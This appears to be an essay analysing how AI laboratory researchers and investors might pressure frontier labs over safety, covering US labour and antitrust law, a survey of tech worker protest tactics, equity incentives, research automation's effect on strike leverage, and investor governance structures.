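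Alexander's main legal claim is correct. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

However, the Act excludes supervisors and managers, which Alexander doesn't mention. A senior researcher who uses her own judgement in directing a team may therefore have no protection, and she may be the person the company would find hardest to replace.

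Strikes over product safety have weaker legal protection than strikes over working conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that workers could campaign on matters beyond their own workplace, but said that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. The National Labor Relations Board applied this distinction in 2004 to nurses who had told state officials that a care home was too hot. It held that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect them because they were acting out of concern for the residents, not over their own working conditions. In an older case, the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

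Researchers who strike because a model might kill members of the public would be in much the same position as the nurses. Alexander recognises this and suggests choosing issues that concern both safety and working conditions, such as the size of safety teams, protection for whistleblowers and the automation of researchers' own jobs. These would give employees a better case, but their case also depends on what they demand. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court listed product type and design among decisions that affect employment only indirectly, so even a certified union probably couldn't make a company bargain over a model's architecture.

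In the looped-transformer example, researchers who refused to work on that project but kept doing other paid work would be conducting a partial strike, which the Board generally doesn't protect. To be protected, they would have to stop work altogether.

Alexander is nearly right that companies can replace strikers and then dismiss them. Since 1938 the Supreme Court has let employers hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands, but the replaced strikers keep a claim to suitable vacancies. Employers can't permanently replace people who strike against an unfair labour practice, such as firing organisers. The usual remedy for an illegal dismissal is reinstatement with back pay, but this can take years, so it would be little use to researchers who think the important decisions will be made within a year.

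Workers elsewhere in the value chain face a further restriction, because a union may not call a strike at one company to make it stop doing business with another. In 1982 the US Supreme Court applied this rule to dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their purpose was political. OpenAI's researchers could strike against OpenAI without breaking the rule, but a union might break it by calling a strike of a cloud company's technicians to make the company stop serving OpenAI.

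### Antitrust and joint refusals

Alexander also says that agreements between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. This is true while the unions pursue their own interests and don't combine with non-labour groups, the conditions the Supreme Court set for the exemption in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). In 1945 the Court refused the exemption to an electricians' union in New York that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out other companies' equipment.

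Two independent staff groups could therefore probably coordinate strikes over working conditions. An agreement about which models to build would be less certain to qualify, and one that Altman and Amodei had quietly encouraged could expose both the groups and the companies to antitrust claims. Alexander accepts that his example may be borderline legal. He would still welcome such cases because he expects weak penalties, but this is too optimistic, since people harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses.

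Companies have much less freedom to refuse together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have repeatedly rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous:

- In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.
- In 1986 it ruled against dentists in Indiana who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which they said protected the quality of care.
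- In 1969 the US government accused the leading carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without a trial.

The carmakers' case is the closest parallel to an agreement between laboratories to slow research, but the carmakers were accused of delaying something that would have protected the public. No court has decided whether an agreement to delay a possibly catastrophic technology would be reasonable, so a company's lawyers would probably advise against making one.

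Even announcing a pause could be legally risky. When a company publicly offered to raise its prices if a competitor did the same, the Federal Trade Commission treated the offer as an illegal invitation to collude. In Irving's conditional pause, a laboratory similarly announces that it will keep restricting its work only if its rivals do too. The purpose is very different, though, so the Commission might not object.

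Laboratories can coordinate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. Each can stop for its own reasons. They can write common safety standards through an open process, and they can jointly ask the government to restrain them all, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Companies that take part get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

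AI laboratories face a collective action problem like the one DNA companies face over screening. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. If one leading laboratory did this for another, the two might need government approval.

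### What technology workers have tried

The best systematic record of such protests covers Google and Microsoft. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers from the 1980s to March 2025 and found 11,859 articles, of which 154 were relevant. These described 153 separate actions by workers. Anonymous leaks and mild internal protests such as petitions each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was the workers' own pay and conditions, at 28%, while protests about Palestine or war made up 14%.

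Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Workers may have become more afraid of retaliation, or newspapers may have lost interest, but it is impossible to tell which from the data. Abdalla also says that companies have begun to write contracts that rule out cancellation in response to pressure from workers. JS Tan, who co-wrote a history of the movement, gives a similar account to Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*. Tan says managers at first conceded to open letters, as Google did over Project Maven, but later began to retaliate against the people who wrote them.

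Abdalla then asked current and recent employees who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. They saw four at a time and chose the most and least risky, then the ones with the most and least impact. Actions rated riskier also tended to be rated higher for impact, with a correlation of 0.58. Strikes ranked high on both. Quitting in protest seemed much more effective than quitting quietly, and only a little riskier. Building a competing product stood out for combining high impact with fairly low risk.

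The ratings were consistent, but this shows only that the raters agreed with each other. Only five people completed the full set, and they judged how effective the actions seemed to them. Competing products are an example of what such ratings can miss. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started their own company in 2021 (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. It also became one of the rivals that OpenAI's managers can cite when they say they can't slow down.

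Abdalla concludes that technology workers need a "radical flank", a faction with more extreme aims and methods whose existence makes moderates look reasonable. His model is the American civil rights movement, where he thinks politicians preferred dealing with Martin Luther King to dealing with Malcolm X. He acknowledges that research on the effect is mixed. In one study he cites, violent flanks increased repression but did not necessarily hurt the cause.

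Abdalla's list of actions includes sabotage and violence, which the raters thought had the most impact, but their opinion is poor evidence for such a claim. Researchers at AI laboratories are influential partly because the public and executives regard them as responsible experts. Violence would hurt people and destroy that reputation. But Abdalla says a radical flank needn't be violent. Employees who demand an immediate halt and resign when they don't get it could be one, and might make a modest request for outside auditors easier to grant.

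### Pay, replacements and automated research

AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which employees receive over several years. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any, so he gave up all of them. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Colleagues who stayed until it went public in November had good reason not to damage its prospects. Curi reports that competition for staff in 2025 raised the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the scarcity that gives researchers bargaining power also greatly increases the money they risk by using it.

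Rich employees can afford to leave once they have sold some shares, so equity probably discourages people from leaving most just before a listing or a share sale.

Researchers have more leverage than most workers because they are harder to replace, but a laboratory only needs a replacement who is good enough. Researchers who leave over safety often go to a rival. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, moved to a similar job at Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that a reputation for safety could help a company recruit. Such moves help the more careful company but may not reduce the total amount of frontier research.

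AI may become the most important replacement for skilled staff. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. It had also said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

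These figures come from companies that benefit from reporting impressive results, and they don't mean that the companies could do without a quarter of their researchers. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

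A rough calculation shows what could happen to a strike as the automated share grows. Suppose AI can do a fraction *a* of a laboratory's research without the strikers, and that a fraction *s* of the staff strike. If the rest of the work is spread evenly among the staff, the laboratory loses *s*(1 − *a*) of its research. When half the staff strike, the results are:

| Research AI can do without the strikers | Research lost |
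|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 26% | 37% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.5% |

Automation might concentrate the staff's power in fewer people before removing it. If every large experiment needs a decision from one of ten people, those ten could together stop the laboratory, however much of the remaining work is automated. They would probably be senior, with large shareholdings and close ties to the executives, so they might be the least likely to strike.

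Alexander thinks automation could begin to make AI lab employees obsolete as soon as 2027. After the research organisation METR published a report on the speed of AI research in November, several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks some of them revised too far, and advises readers to prepare also for a world that looks mostly normal in 2029. An employee who saves her influence for a later emergency is relying on the slower forecasts being right.

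### Investors that sell to the companies they own

Frontier laboratories depend on new money much more than weapons makers do, so investors who withheld it could do more than slightly raise the cost of capital. But the largest investors also sell the laboratories the chips and computing they spend the money on. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing that runs on Nvidia chips. Amazon and Google also own parts of Anthropic, rent computing to it and offer its models to their own cloud customers.

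If a cloud company that invests in a laboratory withheld both money and computing, it would pose a far more serious threat to the laboratory than if it sold its shares. But it has unusually strong reasons not to do this. It would risk its sales to the laboratory, the value of its stake and its cloud business, because cloud customers could move to a competitor that still offers the laboratory's models.

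The laboratories have also limited what investors can order them to do. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company, but the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Court filings that year showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Under the structure Anthropic published in 2023, a trust whose members own no shares in the company would eventually elect most of the directors, although a large enough majority of shareholders could change this without the trust's consent.

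These arrangements are meant to protect the companies' missions from investors who want faster profits, but they would equally obstruct an investor who wanted more caution. Formal rights mattered little in 2023, when Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board but still helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman by offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

No major investor is publicly known to have withheld money from a frontier laboratory because of catastrophic risk, but investors have imposed other conditions. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't reorganised its business by the end of the year. Investors can therefore use money to change how a laboratory is run, and in this case they used it to make OpenAI a more conventional company.

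Warnings have not deterred investors either. OpenAI used to tell them that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that money might not mean much after AGI. During the alarm of September 2026, NDTV reported that the company was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion. Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion ten weeks after Coxon's resignation. American securities law required Anthropic to describe the main risks to buyers of its shares in its S-1 registration statement. Such disclosure helps protect a company against claims from shareholders who later lose money, but doesn't oblige it to make its products safer.

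Anthropic also abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, according to a critic's list of the company's recent decisions reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Investors who wanted such a commitment could have made it a condition of buying shares, but none is known to have done so.

One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation because they would otherwise lose their best researchers. This investor may therefore stop calling for this once AI can do the researchers' work.
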